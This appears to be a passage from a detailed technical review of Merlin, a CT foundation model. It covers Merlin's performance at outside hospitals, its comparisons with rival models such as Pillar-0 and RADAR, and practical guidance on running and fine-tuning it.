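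Blankemeier and colleagues also blame reporting style. Stanford's radiologists describe normal organs with a standard template, while those at site 1 use their own words. This can't have changed Merlin's answers, because the model receives only the scan and the team's prompts in the zero-shot test, but it could have changed the labels. A search for "no ascites" may skip a report that says "no free fluid is seen", which would have been a good negative example, or count it as positive if the search handles negation badly. Part of the drop may therefore come from wrong labels.

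Site 1's patients were also about eight years older on average, and 31% of its scans used a tube voltage of 140 kV, compared with 3% at Stanford. With so many differences, the results can't show which one mattered most. The team could isolate the effect of slice thickness by averaging Stanford's own scans into 5 mm slices and rerunning the test.

### Canon scanners at site 2

Site 2 has thin slices, but 96% of its scans came from Canon machines, and Merlin had never trained on a Canon scan. Manufacturers process the raw X-ray data differently, which affects noise, sharpness and contrast.

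Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their scanners, so it is hard to measure the effect of the scanner alone. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) avoids this problem by using a phantom, an artificial body that stays the same from one scanner to the next. Even at the same radiation dose, image features, including those from a pretrained neural network, clustered strongly by manufacturer. Merlin wasn't part of that study, but the result makes the team's explanation for site 2 plausible.

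Site 3 is the most like Stanford, with mostly GE scanners and thin slices. The team points to a difference in tube voltage, since Stanford took 38% of its scans at 100 kV and site 3 took almost none. This is a weak reason to expect Merlin to perform worse there, because 120 kV was also the most common setting in its training data.

### An independent test in Pennsylvania

Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations*, ran zero-shot Merlin on 14,290 contrast-enhanced abdominal scans from the Penn Medicine BioBank. Merlin's average AUROC over the same 30 findings was 0.656. Dahal and colleagues had measured 0.72 on Stanford's public test set, but they used different prompts.

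The table first lists the seven findings on which Blankemeier and colleagues say Merlin stayed strong at site 1, then the four they call more challenging, and finally another emergency.

| Finding | Positive scans | Merlin's AUROC at Penn (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged spleen | 527 | 0.885 (0.868–0.902) |
| Gallbladder surgically removed | 1,767 | 0.862 (0.853–0.871) |
| Fluid around the lungs | 902 | 0.857 (0.841–0.872) |
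| Swelling throughout the soft tissues | 494 | 0.831 (0.809–0.853) |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 417 | 0.780 (0.759–0.801) |
| Fluid in the abdomen | 2,201 | 0.713 (0.699–0.726) |
| Enlarged prostate | 911 | 0.546 (0.526–0.564) |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 1,424 | 0.599 (0.582–0.616) |
| Cancer that has spread | 1,619 | 0.597 (0.583–0.612) |
| Appendicitis | 246 | 0.534 (0.500–0.571) |
| Free air | 258 | 0.528 (0.493–0.561) |
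| Bowel obstruction | 494 | 0.524 (0.500–0.549) |

The two studies mostly agree. Merlin recognizes large, obvious changes at a new hospital, but it is barely better than guessing for appendicitis, free air and bowel obstruction. A hospital that used Merlin without further training to prioritize urgent abdominal scans would get almost no benefit for those three emergencies. In all, 13 of the 30 findings scored below 0.60.

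The exception is the enlarged prostate. If half the scans were of women, a model that could only tell men from women would score about 0.75, so Merlin's 0.546 is suspiciously low and may reflect a bad prompt. Wu and colleagues describe using one phrase for "present" and one for "absent" rather than the Stanford team's varied lists, so their results may understate what Merlin can do. They also labeled the scans by matching phrases in reports, and they were comparing Merlin with a competing model of their own.

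### Matching scans to reports at site 1

The team repeated the matching test on 7,000 scans and reports from the out-of-state hospital. Blankemeier and colleagues write that Merlin's performance dropped but was still five to seven times better than the baselines'.

That five- to sevenfold lead is much smaller than Merlin's lead at Stanford, where it ranked the right findings section first 69.6% of the time in pools of 64, about 33 times as often as the better baseline. If the baselines were again close to guessing, at about 1.6% to 2.1%, a five- to sevenfold lead would mean Merlin was right between about 8% and 15% of the time. This is only an estimate, but Merlin's accuracy must have fallen much more than it did for findings.

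Reporting style is a better explanation here, because the reports are part of the model's input. Merlin may also have relied on clues that only work at Stanford, such as a particular radiologist's phrasing. The thick slices must also have made matching harder.

*Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the team's idea of using retrieval to find earlier patients with similar scans. All the CT models it tested on finding similar cases performed near chance. The paper suggests that a model can match scans because they share a scanner or protocol, and it recommends keyword searches of reports instead.

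### What the chest test measured

Site 3 also supplied 63,711 chest scans, which the language model labeled from their reports. The team left Merlin's image encoder unchanged and ran 57,468 of the scans through it to train a linear probe (a single-layer classifier) for each of 24 conditions. The team then tested the probes on the other 6,243 scans.

The team did the same with three other models, CT-CLIP, M3FM and CT-FM. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2026) introduced CT-CLIP, which learned from chest scans and reports in CT-RATE, a public collection. M3FM is a model for lung cancer screening, and CT-FM was trained on images alone.

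Merlin's average AUROC was 24.7% higher than CT-CLIP's and 14.0% higher than M3FM's. The paper describes it as equivalent to CT-FM's. If Merlin had scored 0.80, for example, CT-CLIP would have scored 0.64 and M3FM 0.70. The paper also reports that Merlin led the three models by an average of 12.3%. If that is the simple average of the three leads, CT-FM must have scored about 2% higher than Merlin.

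The result is impressive for a model trained on abdominal scans. It means the 2,048 numbers in Merlin's embedding of a chest scan contain a good deal of information about chest disease. But the probes learned to use those numbers from 57,468 labeled chest scans, nearly four times as many scans as Merlin trained on. Those scans came from the same hospital as the test scans, so the probes could also adjust to that hospital's scanners. The test therefore doesn't show that Merlin can read chest scans without training on them, or that the probes would work at another hospital.

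Merlin's training scans included part of the chest, although NIH describes it as completely absent. Abdominal scans show the base of the lungs, and one of the twelve parts of each training report describes it. Eight of the 24 conditions tested on chest scans, including fluid around the lungs and hiatal hernia, closely match findings from the abdominal test. Two more, liver cysts and liver masses, are outside the chest.

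Merlin loses its lead over CT-CLIP when it has no chest labels to learn from. Wu and colleagues gave each model a chest finding and 64 scans, only one of which had it. Merlin ranked that scan in its top ten 32.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for CT-CLIP and 15.6% for guessing. *Virtual-Eyes* (2025) reports that Merlin's AUROC on lung cancer screening scans stayed between 0.50 and 0.60 however the researchers prepared the images.

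Merlin's tie with CT-FM may not hold on other datasets either. On CT-RATE, *nnFoundation* reports an AUROC of 0.766 for Merlin and 0.826 for CT-FM, with confidence intervals that are far apart.

### Tests that the team ran only at Stanford

The outside tests cover 33 of the 752 tasks: the 30 abdominal findings, spine fractures and the two matching tasks. Another 20 tasks, the organ outlines, were tested on a public collection, but the team first trained Merlin further on scans from that collection. The other 699 tasks (93%) have results only from Stanford. They are the 692 phenotypes, the six five-year predictions and report writing.

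The most important missing test is of five-year disease prediction at another hospital, because a model could learn how Stanford records diagnoses and fail elsewhere, even with identical scanners. That hospital would need old scans and at least five years of later records. Phenotype prediction would be easier to test, since the only records needed are the diagnosis codes from the same visit as the scan.

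Other researchers have partly filled the gap for diagnosis and reports. *A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) covers 53 abdominal diseases at two centers. Even after training at the first center, Merlin's average AUROC for diagnosis fell from 0.765 there to 0.686 at the second. Training on the first center's reports improved the reports Merlin wrote at the second, raising their score on GREEN, a measure of clinical errors, from 5 to 27 out of 100.

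### No results by race, sex or age

Blankemeier and colleagues give the age and sex of patients at every site. They also give race for the out-of-state hospital, where 79% of the 5,804 patients were non-Hispanic White. They don't report Merlin's performance by age, sex or race, at Stanford or elsewhere.

Some groups at that hospital were too small for a useful comparison. It had 87 Asian patients, for example, so a finding present in 3% of people would appear in two or three of them. But each site had thousands of men and thousands of women, so the team could have compared the sexes.

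*BenchX* (2026) shows that the public Stanford scans can be used to compare a model's performance across patient groups. It tests cancer-detection models, not Merlin itself, and finds markedly lower F1 scores for patients aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80 than for those in between. Scores were also lower for men than for women, and lower for White and Black patients than for Asian patients. Differences in tumor size or type could explain some of these gaps, which an average over all patients would have hidden.

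### Checks for a hospital to make on its own scans

A hospital that wants to use Merlin needs its own test, and the outside results suggest what to include.

1. Compare the hospital's scanner makers, slice thickness, tube voltage and use of contrast dye with Stanford's. If the usual series has 5 mm slices, find out whether the scanner can also save thin ones.
2. Take consecutive scans, so that each finding is as common in the test as in daily work. Have radiologists label a sample to check any labels that come from phrase matching or a language model.
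3. Calculate AUROC for each finding separately. With 50 positive scans, an AUROC of 0.85 has an interval of about ±0.07, and finding 50 cases of something present in 2% of patients takes about 2,500 scans.
4. Try several wordings of the prompts and choose a cut-off for each finding on one set of local scans, then count missed cases and false alarms on a different set of patients.
5. Break the results down by scanner, slice thickness, sex, age and race. A network with several hospitals should test each one.
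6. For five-year prediction, use scans that are at least five years old, and compare Merlin with a simple model that knows only age and sex.
7. Repeat the test after buying a new scanner or changing the software that builds the images, since either can change how the same body looks to the model.

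## Comparing Merlin with other AI systems for CT

The Merlin paper does not compare the model with a commercial cancer detector or with radiologists, though some descriptions of the results might give readers that impression. NIH wrote that Merlin surpassed similar tools in "tasks they were specifically built to handle", and Blankemeier and colleagues write that it beat "carefully chosen single-task baseline models".

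### The models in the paper

| Type | Models | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| General 2D models | OpenCLIP, BioMedCLIP, ResNetCLIP | Read single slices |
| Slice-combining models | The same three, with an added layer | Merge 160 slices into one embedding |
| Image-only 3D models | Swin UNETR, ResNet152 | Learn from scans without reports or codes |
| Other groups' embedding models | Google's CT Foundation, Microsoft's MedImageInsight | Turn a scan into numbers for a new classifier |
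| Chest CT models | CT-CLIP, M3FM, CT-FM | Compared on chest scans only |
| Models for other tasks | RadFM, nnU-Net | Write reports; outline organs |

Two of the ten models in the first three groups are off-the-shelf versions of OpenCLIP and BioMedCLIP. The team trained the other eight itself, including versions of those two fine-tuned on slices. These experiments are useful for learning how best to build a model from Stanford's data, but they can't show how Merlin would do against a tool that another group had refined for one disease.

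NIH's wording fits nnU-Net and the chest models best. Even M3FM, designed for lung cancer screening, was tested on detecting 24 chest conditions.

Blankemeier and colleagues acknowledge that few public models for abdominal CT were available for comparison. But there are tools for single diseases, such as Alibaba's Grape, which detects and outlines stomach cancer on 3D CT scans, according to the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post. A fair comparison with Grape would need scans from patients in whom endoscopy had confirmed or ruled out stomach cancer, and Merlin would probably need further training on such cases.

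### Training one layer or the whole network

The team compared encoders on the 30 abdominal findings and the diagnosis codes, first by training only one new layer (a linear probe), then by training the whole network. The table shows Merlin's relative lead when the full training set was used.

| Compared with | F1 for findings, single layer | F1 for findings, whole network | AUROC for codes, single layer | AUROC for codes, whole network |
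|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 2D models | 54.7% | 8.1% | 59.3% | 9.4% |
| Slice-combining models | 32.1% | 18.0% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| Image-only 3D models | 41.1% | 8.1% | 35.8% | 5.3% |

Blankemeier and colleagues state some of these gaps backwards. They write that the 2D models' F1 was 54.7% lower than Merlin's. Merlin's probe scored 0.641, so the 2D models would have scored 0.29, but the fine-tuned ones scored between 0.423 and 0.427. Merlin's score must have been about 54.7% higher than theirs. Similarly, an AUROC 59.3% lower than Merlin's would be about 0.33, far worse than guessing. If Merlin's AUROC was 59.3% higher instead, the 2D models' would be about 0.51.

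The 35.8% for the image-only models probably has the same problem. If so, these models' AUROC would be about 0.60, rather than the 0.52 that a literal reading gives. The higher figure fits better with the paper's statement that the image-only models did 12% better than the 2D and slice-combining models.

When the team trained the whole networks, the 2D models' F1 scores rose to between 0.556 and 0.576. An 8.1% lead would put Merlin at about 0.61, slightly below its score when they trained only a single layer. So the gap narrowed because the 2D models improved a lot and Merlin didn't.

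One reason is that a linear probe can use only what an encoder already extracts. If a 2D encoder doesn't extract liver texture, the new layer can't recover it, whatever its weights. Training the whole network lets the encoder learn to extract it. Merlin's encoder had already learned from Stanford's reports to extract many such features, so it had less to gain from further training.

The probes may also have been trained too little. With the optimizer the team used, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, which started at 0.00001. With batches of 128, for example, ten passes through the training data take about 1,200 steps, so a weight could move by only about 0.012, which is no more than the typical size of the layer's random starting weights. Encoders that output more or larger numbers would have an advantage, because the same small change in the weights has a bigger effect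 on the probe's output.

Two results support this explanation. The fine-tuned 2D models had already trained for 100 epochs on the same diagnosis codes, yet their probes predicted those codes barely better than guessing. MedImageInsight's AUROC for the codes also rose by 52.5% when its probe was trained on all the data instead of a tenth. It reached about 0.68 to 0.70 with all the data, so it must have been around 0.45 with a tenth, which is worse than guessing.

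The whole-network results are therefore the better guide for a group with thousands of labeled scans. For such a group, Merlin's advantage in F1 could be small. The two image-only versions of Merlin's network came within 3.5% of Merlin's F1, and training on unlabeled images first had improved their F1 by only 1.8%. Merlin still led them by 17% in AUPRC for diagnosis codes, but it had already trained on those codes.

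Blankemeier and colleagues conclude that training with reports is better than training on images alone. That may be true, but the image-only models processed much less data in training. They trained for 50,000 steps on pieces of scans, in batches of one or three, or a few hundred thousand pieces at most. Merlin processed about 1.5 million whole scans, counting repeats.

The short initial training of the models that combine slices also seems to have hurt their performance. Although they received every slice, they trailed Merlin by more than the single-slice models did when the whole network was trained.

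### MedImageInsight and Google's CT Foundation

According to the paper, MedImageInsight's F1 for findings was 33.8% lower than Merlin's, but the way the team prepared the scans may have lowered MedImageInsight's score. The team split each scan into 160 slices, saved them as PNG images, and took the median of the slices' embeddings, which can hide a finding visible in only a few slices.

Low contrast was probably another problem. A standard PNG image has 256 shades of gray, so each shade covers about 8 units of Merlin's 2,000-Hounsfield-unit range. A liver lesion 40 units darker than its surroundings therefore differs from them by only five shades.

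CT Foundation is a stronger comparison because it processes whole volumes. Merlin's F1 was 5.0% higher when a single new layer was trained on each model's embeddings, and 4.1% higher with small multi-layer networks. With a tenth of the labels, the multi-layer networks did about equally well on findings using either model's embeddings.

Merlin's 5.0% lead over CT Foundation is a difference of about 0.03 (0.641 against about 0.61). CT Foundation's score is well inside Merlin's confidence interval of 0.574 to 0.701. Because both models read the same scans, the difference may be more certain than that interval implies, but the paper's text doesn't give an interval for the difference.

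Merlin also had an advantage because its encoder had already trained on these scans and on the reports that the team used to label findings. As far as is publicly known, CT Foundation was not trained on Stanford's reports.

Google hasn't released CT Foundation's weights, training method or details of how it prepares scans, so the Stanford team uploaded 25,528 scans to a Google storage bucket and got back 1,408 numbers for each. The researchers couldn't check whether the service handled their files properly, and they note that differences in preparation could have affected the results. They also couldn't train CT Foundation's whole network, and Merlin's lead over the other models shrank most when whole networks were trained. A hospital that wants to repeat the comparison has to send its patients' scans to Google, and the results may change if Google updates the model.

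### Pillar-0 at Stanford and UCSF

The most informative later comparison is in *Pillar-0* (Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The paper introduced a model trained on 42,990 abdominal CT scans from UCSF, along with chest and head CT scans and breast MRI scans. For each hospital, the researchers used a language model to extract findings from the radiology reports, then trained a linear probe for each finding on each model's embeddings.

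| Model | Training data | AUROC on Stanford scans, 202 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | Mixed medical images | 0.721 |
| MedGemma | Mixed medical images | 0.726 |
| MedImageInsight | Mixed medical images | 0.749 |
| Merlin | Stanford | 0.806 |
| Pillar-0 | UCSF | 0.822 |
| Pillar-0, retrained | Stanford only | 0.822 |
| Pillar-0, trained further | UCSF, then Stanford | 0.849 |

On Stanford's scans, Merlin was clearly better than three general 2D models, even when another team trained the probes. Its AUROC was about 8% higher than MedImageInsight's. These results support part of the Merlin paper's claim.

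Pillar-0 beat Merlin on those scans without having trained on any of them. When Agrawal and colleagues retrained it from scratch on Merlin's data, it got the same score as before using only the reports, while Merlin had used both reports and diagnosis codes. Pillar-0's 0.016 lead over Merlin must come from the method, not from having more scans or data from a different hospital.

Merlin compresses everything from air to bone into one brightness scale. Pillar-0 receives several versions of the scan, each covering a different range of densities, much as a radiologist switches between display settings for lung, soft tissue and bone. The Stanford-trained Pillar-0 scored 0.776 with a single range and 0.766 with a smaller text encoder. Both scores are below Merlin's 0.806, so Pillar-0 needed both the multiple ranges and the larger text encoder to outperform Merlin. A group that wants to improve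 Merlin could start by adding density ranges, which requires no more data.

The ranking changed on 14,230 abdominal scans from UCSF. Pillar-0 came first with a score of 0.864 over 210 findings, MedGemma came second with 0.779, and Merlin appears to have come last of the five models with 0.744. Merlin had led MedGemma by 0.080 on Stanford's scans but trailed it by about 0.035 on UCSF's. Pillar-0's lead over Merlin grew from 0.016 to about 0.12, though Pillar-0 had the advantage of being trained on UCSF scans.

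Most hospitals supplied no training data for Merlin, so the comparison at UCSF is a more realistic test for them. It suggests that much of Merlin's lead over 2D models at Stanford came from training on Stanford's scans. The Merlin paper's outside tests didn't reveal this because the 2D models in those tests had also trained on Stanford data.

Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to detect bleeding in the brain on head scans. Pillar-0 reached an AUROC of 0.95 with 2.5% of the training scans. Merlin needed 75% to reach that score, and a 3D transformer first trained on ordinary videos needed 50%. Training first on abdominal scans was therefore no better for this task than training first on videos.

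Unlike Merlin, Pillar-0 has also been tested against an established single-disease tool. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict future lung cancer from a screening scan and compared it with Sybil, which does the same job, on the main trial's test set and at two outside hospitals. For cancer within one year, Pillar-0's AUROC was 0.945 against Sybil's 0.915 on the trial data, 0.908 against 0.859 at Massachusetts General Hospital, and 0.968 against 0.951 at a hospital in Taiwan. This shows that a general model can be a good starting point for a specialized one, but not that it can beat a specialized one without further training.

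### RADAR and its test with radiologists

Alibaba's DAMO Academy and the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University published RADAR, another general model for abdominal CT, in *Science* on 18 September 2026. According to the project's repository, *RADAR*, the model trained on more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced scans, about 26 times as many as Merlin. It covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures. Its average AUROC was 0.913 in nearly 40,000 consecutive clinical cases, according to 财闻's *杭州研发全球首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026).

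Like Merlin, RADAR learns from reports without manual labels. Both split the reports by organ, but Merlin compares each piece of text with an embedding of the whole scan. RADAR first locates the organs, then matches each organ's text with the part of the scan that shows it. This makes it easier to learn what a small pancreatic lesion looks like, because the text about the pancreas isn't matched with the rest of the abdomen. But *Semantically Calibrated Evidence Composition for CT Vision-Language Learning* (You, Gong and Chu, 2026) points out that organ-by-organ matching can lose relationships between organs and miss findings outside the chosen list of organs.

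The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that RADAR's developers also compared it with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, 11 senior and 15 junior, on scans from 300 patients. On average, RADAR did better than 23 of them, and the other three, all senior, did slightly better than RADAR. With RADAR's help, the radiologists' sensitivity (the share of real findings they caught) rose by about 10%, and their reading time fell by 30.7%. In some of the tests, junior radiologists with RADAR had higher sensitivity than senior ones.

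This is much stronger evidence of usefulness than anything published about Merlin, but it has gaps. The repository and the two news reports don't give the change in false alarms, and a radiologist can raise sensitivity just by reporting more suspicious findings. It is also unclear whether the 10% is relative or in percentage points, so a starting sensitivity of 60% could have risen to 66% or to 70%. In everyday work, radiologists also have the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results, which could narrow RADAR's lead over them.

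The model's main developers also ran the study. Zhejiang University's *Rapid Abdominal Diagnosis With AI & Radiology (RADAR)*, the study's registration, lists it as observational and describes the collaboration with DAMO Academy. Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the hospital that helped develop the model, told 财闻 that it remained excellent in a second round of clinical validation.

No published score compares RADAR directly with Merlin, but a comparison is possible. The repository lists a second model, RADAR+, trained from scratch on Merlin's training scans. Testing RADAR+ on Merlin's test set would show whether RADAR's method is better when both models are trained on the same scans. Testing the original RADAR on the same test set would show the combined effect of its method and its much larger dataset.

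### Who else has tested Merlin

The table collects other groups' results. Scores are AUROCs, and a dash means there is no single rival score to compare with Merlin's.

| Tester | Test data | Merlin | Rivals | Tester's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Stanford, 202 findings | 0.806 | 0.822 | Built Pillar-0, but four also co-wrote the Merlin paper |
| Agrawal and colleagues | UCSF, 210 findings | 0.744 | 0.864 | The same, with Pillar-0 on its home data |
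| Dahal and colleagues | Stanford, 30 findings | 0.72 from prompts | 0.75–0.83 with labels | Proposed a rival method |
| Wu and colleagues | Penn Medicine, 30 findings | 0.656 from prompts | – | Built a rival model |
| *A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* | Two centers, 53 diseases | 0.765 and 0.686 | – | Built the benchmark |
| *Virtual-Eyes* | Lung cancer screening scans | 0.507, or 0.567 after cleaning up the images | – | Built the clean-up software |

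Most of these testers were promoting their own work. Their results may still be right, but developers tend to spend more time tuning their own method than the baseline, and they are less likely to publish a new model that loses to Merlin. The Merlin paper has the opposite bias, because Merlin's developers chose and trained most of the models they compared it with.

Some of the tests also go beyond Merlin's training. The multi-center benchmark of Merlin, Pillar-0 and three other models uses scans without contrast dye, which were very rare in Merlin's training data. That may partly explain Merlin's lower scores there.

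*INFORM-CT* (2025) tests Merlin on recommending how to follow up incidental findings, which are abnormalities that a scan reveals by chance. The researchers wrote out each possible decision as text, along with facts such as the patient's age, and used Merlin's embeddings to choose the text most similar to the scan. But follow-up guidelines often depend on a lesion's exact size, which the embeddings may not capture, and the radiology reports Merlin was trained on rarely read like decision rules. The researchers' system did worse when Merlin replaced its organ-outlining tools. This is a reason not to use Merlin for follow-up decisions, but it doesn't show much about how well Merlin detects the abnormalities.

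Comparisons based on few scans can be almost meaningless. *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.750 for Merlin on aortic aneurysm in Stanford scans, compared with 0.749 to 0.868 for five other methods. The test included only 17 positive and 79 negative scans. By a standard formula, the confidence interval for Merlin's score is about ±0.14, which is wide enough to include all five other scores.

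### Why RADAR's 0.913 can't be set against Merlin's 0.812

RADAR's 0.913 is an average over findings described in reports, while Merlin's 0.812 is an average over diagnosis codes, many for conditions that a scan may not show.

Even when two tests both use findings, the choice of findings can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose model A has an AUROC of 0.90 on easy findings and 0.65 on hard ones, and model B has 0.87 and 0.62. If A's developers test it on ten easy and ten hard findings, its average is 0.775. If B's developers test it on sixteen easy findings and four hard ones, its average is 0.82, so B looks better even though it is worse on both kinds.

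Scores also depend on which scans count as negative. The Stanford team's main test counts a scan as negative only if the report rules the finding out. Another group testing for appendicitis might also count scans whose reports don't mention it. That would add many patients with nothing wrong near the appendix, who are easier to tell apart from real cases.

A fair comparison would therefore start with the same scans and labels for every model. Merlin's public test set is a reasonable place to begin, but researchers need to state which scans they used. *NV-Reason-CT* notes that 43 of the 5,125 released test scans have a report but no row in the label file for the 30 findings, leaving 5,082 labeled scans.

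Researchers should also adapt every model to the task in the same way. If they give one model only text prompts but train another on labels, they can't separate the quality of the models from the benefit of the labels. If they train a new layer on each model's embeddings, they should use validation scans to choose the learning rate separately for each model, so that a badly trained layer doesn't make a good encoder look weak.

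The researchers should then run the test at a hospital that supplied no training data to any of the models, because testing at Stanford would favor Merlin, testing at UCSF would favor Pillar-0, and testing at the hospitals in Zhejiang would favor RADAR. For each finding, they should report a confidence interval for the difference in performance between two models, because anyone choosing between them needs it.

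To test the claim about specialized tools, researchers could choose a disease that already has a good single-disease model, fine-tune Merlin on the same labeled scans, and check both models against biopsies or other confirmed diagnoses. Radiologists could also read the test scans, first with the patient's history and no AI, then several weeks later with each model's help. The researchers would record missed cases, false alarms and reading time.

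## Downloading, running and fine-tuning Merlin

A hospital can download Merlin and try it on its own computers without sending scans to anyone else. The code, weights and training data come from different places and have different terms.

### What the team released

Blankemeier and colleagues distribute the code on GitHub and as a Python package, merlin-vlm. The package page lists version 0.0.7. *How Well Do Generalist CT Foundation Models Differentiate Liver Tumors?* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues, November 2026) tested the same version. The package is only 16 kilobytes because it doesn't include the weights, which are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

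| File on Hugging Face | Use |
|---|---|
| Main weights (1.08 GB) | Embeddings and phenotypes |
| Five-year prediction weights | Risk of the six chronic diseases |
| Report-writing weights | Draft reports |
| nnU-Net files | Outlining organs |
| Sample scan (126 MB) | Checking that the installation works |

Blankemeier and colleagues released Merlin's weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell them as long as the copyright notice stays attached. The license offers no warranty.

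The dataset has stricter terms. Stanford AIMI provides its datasets through the Redivis platform, free for non-commercial research under data use terms. Companies need a separate license for commercial use. According to PYCAD, a medical imaging software company, the project's documentation lists the dataset's contents as the scans, the findings sections of the reports, the official splits, labels for the 30 findings and for five-year disease, and some demographic or scanner details.

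*The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging* (2026) explains that −1 means "unknown" in the findings labels. Treating it as "absent" would teach a model that every finding the radiologist didn't mention was absent. It is also safer to keep the official splits, because the task files lack patient identifiers and researchers who make their own splits from them could put two scans of the same patient in different sets.

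### The report writer's name and license

The report-writing file has "gpt2" in its name, but the Merlin paper describes RadLlama-7B, a much larger model based on Llama 2. The file name is probably left over from an earlier experiment. inventcures' *Merlin CT Report Generation*, an outside test of the released report writer, describes RadLlama-7B with an adapter that turns each position in the scan into 4,096 numbers. This matches the width of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, whereas the largest GPT-2 has a width of 1,600. Users can check which model the file is for by loading it and looking at the shape of the adapter's weights.

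The difference matters for licensing. Featherless' *GREEN-RadLlama2-7b* (2024), a listing for another Stanford model built on RadLlama-7B, gives the model's license as Llama 2. That license has more conditions than MIT, including a ban on using the output to improve language models outside the Llama 2 family. A company should therefore check the terms of the underlying language model before building on Merlin's report writer, even though the Merlin page lists the MIT license.

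### From a CT file to a result

1. Install the package with `pip install merlin-vlm`. The developers' instructions for working from the source code use Python 3.10, and they also provide a way to install the exact software versions they tested.
2. Choose one series from the exam, preferably in the portal venous phase, with slices of 3 mm or less and the whole abdomen in view. Convert it from DICOM to NIfTI, the format of the sample scan, and keep the original Hounsfield units.
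3. Choose a mode from the table below and load the model.
4. Run the scan through the package, which reorients, resamples and crops it as in training. Save the prepared scan and look at a few slices from each direction.
5. Record the package version, the series and the output together, so that someone can repeat the run.

| Command | Output |
|---|---|
| `Merlin()` | Embeddings of 512 numbers for a scan and a text |
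| `Merlin(ImageEmbedding=True)` | 2,048 numbers that describe the scan |
| `Merlin(PhenotypeCls=True)` | A score for each of 1,692 phenotypes |
| `Merlin(FiveYearPred=True)` | A score for each of six diseases |
| `Merlin(RadiologyReport=True)` | A draft report |

Merlin's weights are stored in pickle format, which can contain hidden code that runs when the file is opened. Hugging Face's scan of the main file found only the usual components of stored weights. A hospital's IT department may still want to use PyTorch's weights-only loading option, which blocks code that isn't needed to load the weights.

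Most of these modes need only a modest GPU. *Multimodal Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts for 3D Medical Vision-Language Modeling* (2026), which compares several CT models, reports that Merlin uses 3.0 GB of GPU memory and processes 96 million voxels per second. At that speed, a prepared scan takes less than a tenth of a second, so reading and resampling the file will probably take longer than running the model. The report writer needs far more memory. Its seven billion parameters take up 14 GB at 16 bits each, so a 24 GB card is a sensible minimum.

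Training Merlin takes more memory than running it. Blankemeier and colleagues fine-tuned it for five-year prediction on one 48 GB GPU, with eight scans in each batch.

### Mistakes in preparing the scan

Merlin produces output for any array of numbers of the right shape, so a badly prepared scan doesn't cause an error message. Most preparation mistakes are easy to see in the prepared scan.

| Mistake | How it shows | Remedy |
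|---|---|---|
| Wrong orientation in the file header | The liver is on the wrong side, or the body is upside down | Correct the header and rerun |
| Wrong slice spacing | The body looks squashed or stretched, often with large black areas above and below | Compare the header with the DICOM files |
| Lost Hounsfield units | Air isn't near −1000 in the NIfTI file, or water isn't near 0 | Convert again from the DICOM files |
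| Thick slices | Organ edges look like steps from the side, and small lesions fade | Ask for the thin series |
| Wrong contrast phase | The portal vein and liver are no brighter than on a scan without dye | Choose another series |
| Cropped anatomy | The top of the liver or the pelvis is missing | Cut the scan down to the abdomen first |

A scan with 100 slices spaced 5 mm apart covers 50 cm. If the header wrongly gives the spacing as 1 mm, the software treats the scan as 10 cm tall. The body then fills about 33 of the 160 slices that Merlin receives, and the rest are black.

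Cropping is a common problem with combined scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. Merlin keeps the middle 48 cm, so a 70 cm scan loses 11 cm at each end. This cropping can remove the prostate and bladder, but the model will still give a score for an enlarged prostate.

Even the black padding can mislead a model. Researchers at Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan adapted Merlin to recognize hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer. After publishing their results, they found that the number of slices, and therefore the amount of padding, could help the model tell patients with cancer from those without. In the corrected version, *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model for Institution-Specific HCC Classification*, they cropped the scans around the liver and stretched them to 160 slices instead of padding them, and the scores fell. A simple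 check is to test how well the number of slices alone predicts the label.

### Why the raw scores mislead

A phenotype score of 0.6 doesn't mean the patient has a 60% chance of having the disease. Merlin calculates each score separately, so the highest of several scores doesn't give the most likely diagnosis.

Yamagishi and colleagues tested this on 421 patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, bile duct cancer or cancer that had spread to the liver. They took the highest of the three matching phenotype scores as Merlin's answer, which was right for 45.6% of patients. Always answering that the cancer had spread to the liver would have been right for 52%. Merlin's score for cancer that had spread had an AUROC of 0.37, so patients with such cancer usually scored lower than the others.

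The five-year scores need the same caution. When inventcures ran Merlin on ten scans from another collection, the cardiovascular disease scores were all between 0.54 and 0.63. Only 21% of the training examples for that output were positive, so an average near 0.6 is implausibly high as a probability unless these patients were at exceptional risk. inventcures takes the variation between patients as a sign that the image encoder works, but such a narrow spread over ten patients is weak evidence.

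The draft reports from that test were nearly identical. They described most organs as normal and missed liver masses 10 cm across. inventcures blames this partly on the program always picking the most probable next word, which for most organs leads to "normal". The page cites a phrase about surgically removed ovaries as a sign that the drafts do include some findings from the scans. That phrase may be one of the false reports of removed organs that Corbière and colleagues found to be common.

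### Prompts, a probe or full fine-tuning

The right method depends mainly on how many labeled scans a group has. The numbers in this table are rough.

| Available data | Where to start |
|---|---|
| No labels | Text prompts, with a small labeled set to test them |
| Reports but no labels | More contrastive training on local scans and reports |
| About 50 to a few hundred positive scans | A linear probe |
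| Many hundreds of positive scans, or outlines of lesions | A linear probe first, then fine-tuning if it does better |

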